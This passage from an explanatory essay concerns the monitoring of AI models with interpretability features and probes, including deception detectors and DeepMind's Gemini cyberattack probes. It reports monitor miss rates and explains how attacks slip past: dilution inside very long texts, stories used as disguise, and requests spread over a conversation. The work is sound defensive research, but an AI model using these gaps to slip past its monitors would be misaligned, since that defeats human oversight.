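This seems to meet the 95% standard. But if a lie about a hidden goal is like the borderline deceptions, of which the feature missed 80%, the probability only falls to 17%, so the feature's silence is almost no evidence. To get below 5%, the feature would have to catch at least 79% of lies of this particular kind, regardless of its average over many kinds of deception. If she had started from a 50% suspicion, it would have to catch about 95%.

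### A monitor with one job

The same reasoning favours monitors with a narrow purpose. A monitor needs to match human judgement only on the cases it will handle, and a developer who knows those cases can collect examples of them and test the monitor. Google DeepMind did this for requests to help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its findings informed the monitors Google now uses in its public service.

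They had security experts label short examples, including harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a well-known past breach happened. Like the example of the clinic that keeps its patients' records confidential, these cases require the probe to learn the concept's boundary and not just the topics related to it.

The table compares two of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which received a prompt asking it to classify the same requests.

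| Error | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks inside very long texts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
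| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The plain probe failed almost completely on long texts because it averages its score over all the tokens. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token, and 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as without the request. The selected probe uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, so the surrounding code can't dilute the request. Training on long texts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much.

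"Cyberattack" meant the same thing in the short texts and the long ones. The developers found the failure because they knew users would submit long texts and tested for that. This is a strong argument for narrow monitors, as long as the developer can list the conditions in advance.

But users who want to misuse a model also choose the inputs that the monitor has to classify. Kramár and colleagues accept that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The selected probe missed more than 40% of the attacks disguised as stories, even though nobody had designed the stories to fool that probe in particular.

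Probes also take very little compute, so a developer can combine them with something better. Kramár and colleagues passed a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the selected probe was uncertain, which happened for about 8% of requests. The combination appeared to make fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The overseer could likewise send uncertain cases to her reviewers. Whether this would help with the 16 missed deceptions depends on their scores. The reviewers would see a letter of selected true statements if it activated her feature slightly without triggering the alarm, but not if it scored as completely honest, as in the fund manager's case.

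### Features as a way to discover concepts

Some uses of features hardly require a match. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts researchers hadn't thought of than to detecting ones they already have in mind. In one study they review, researchers looked for features that predicted which of two AI answers people preferred in data for training models. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasized environmental sustainability. A developer with a fixed list of concerns might have checked for a preference for toxicity, but probably not for one against sustainability.

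In another example, a model wrote a line ending in "rabbit" to rhyme with a first line ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was already active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by intervening in the model.

An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it only to generate ideas, because they can test those ideas without it. Suppose a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract more readers, but it responds to only two-thirds of such headlines. The researchers can have people mark all the headlines that mention protests, then check whether those headlines attract more readers. An alarm that missed a third of its cases would have no such second step to make up for the misses.

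A mismatch with human categories can be useful. If the overseer reads the 50 honest actions that her feature flagged and finds that most involve confidentiality, she learns that the feature responds to something broader than deception. She could also look for other features that distinguish the few borderline deceptions her reviewers know about from honest sales letters. One such feature might respond to texts that mention only favourable facts. Her reviewers could then define that category in their own words, label new examples and have someone train a narrow probe for it.

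She would need to test the match on new cases to rule out luck, and finding no suitable feature would prove little. But a feature that was useless for flagging the fund manager's letter could still help her work out what to look for.
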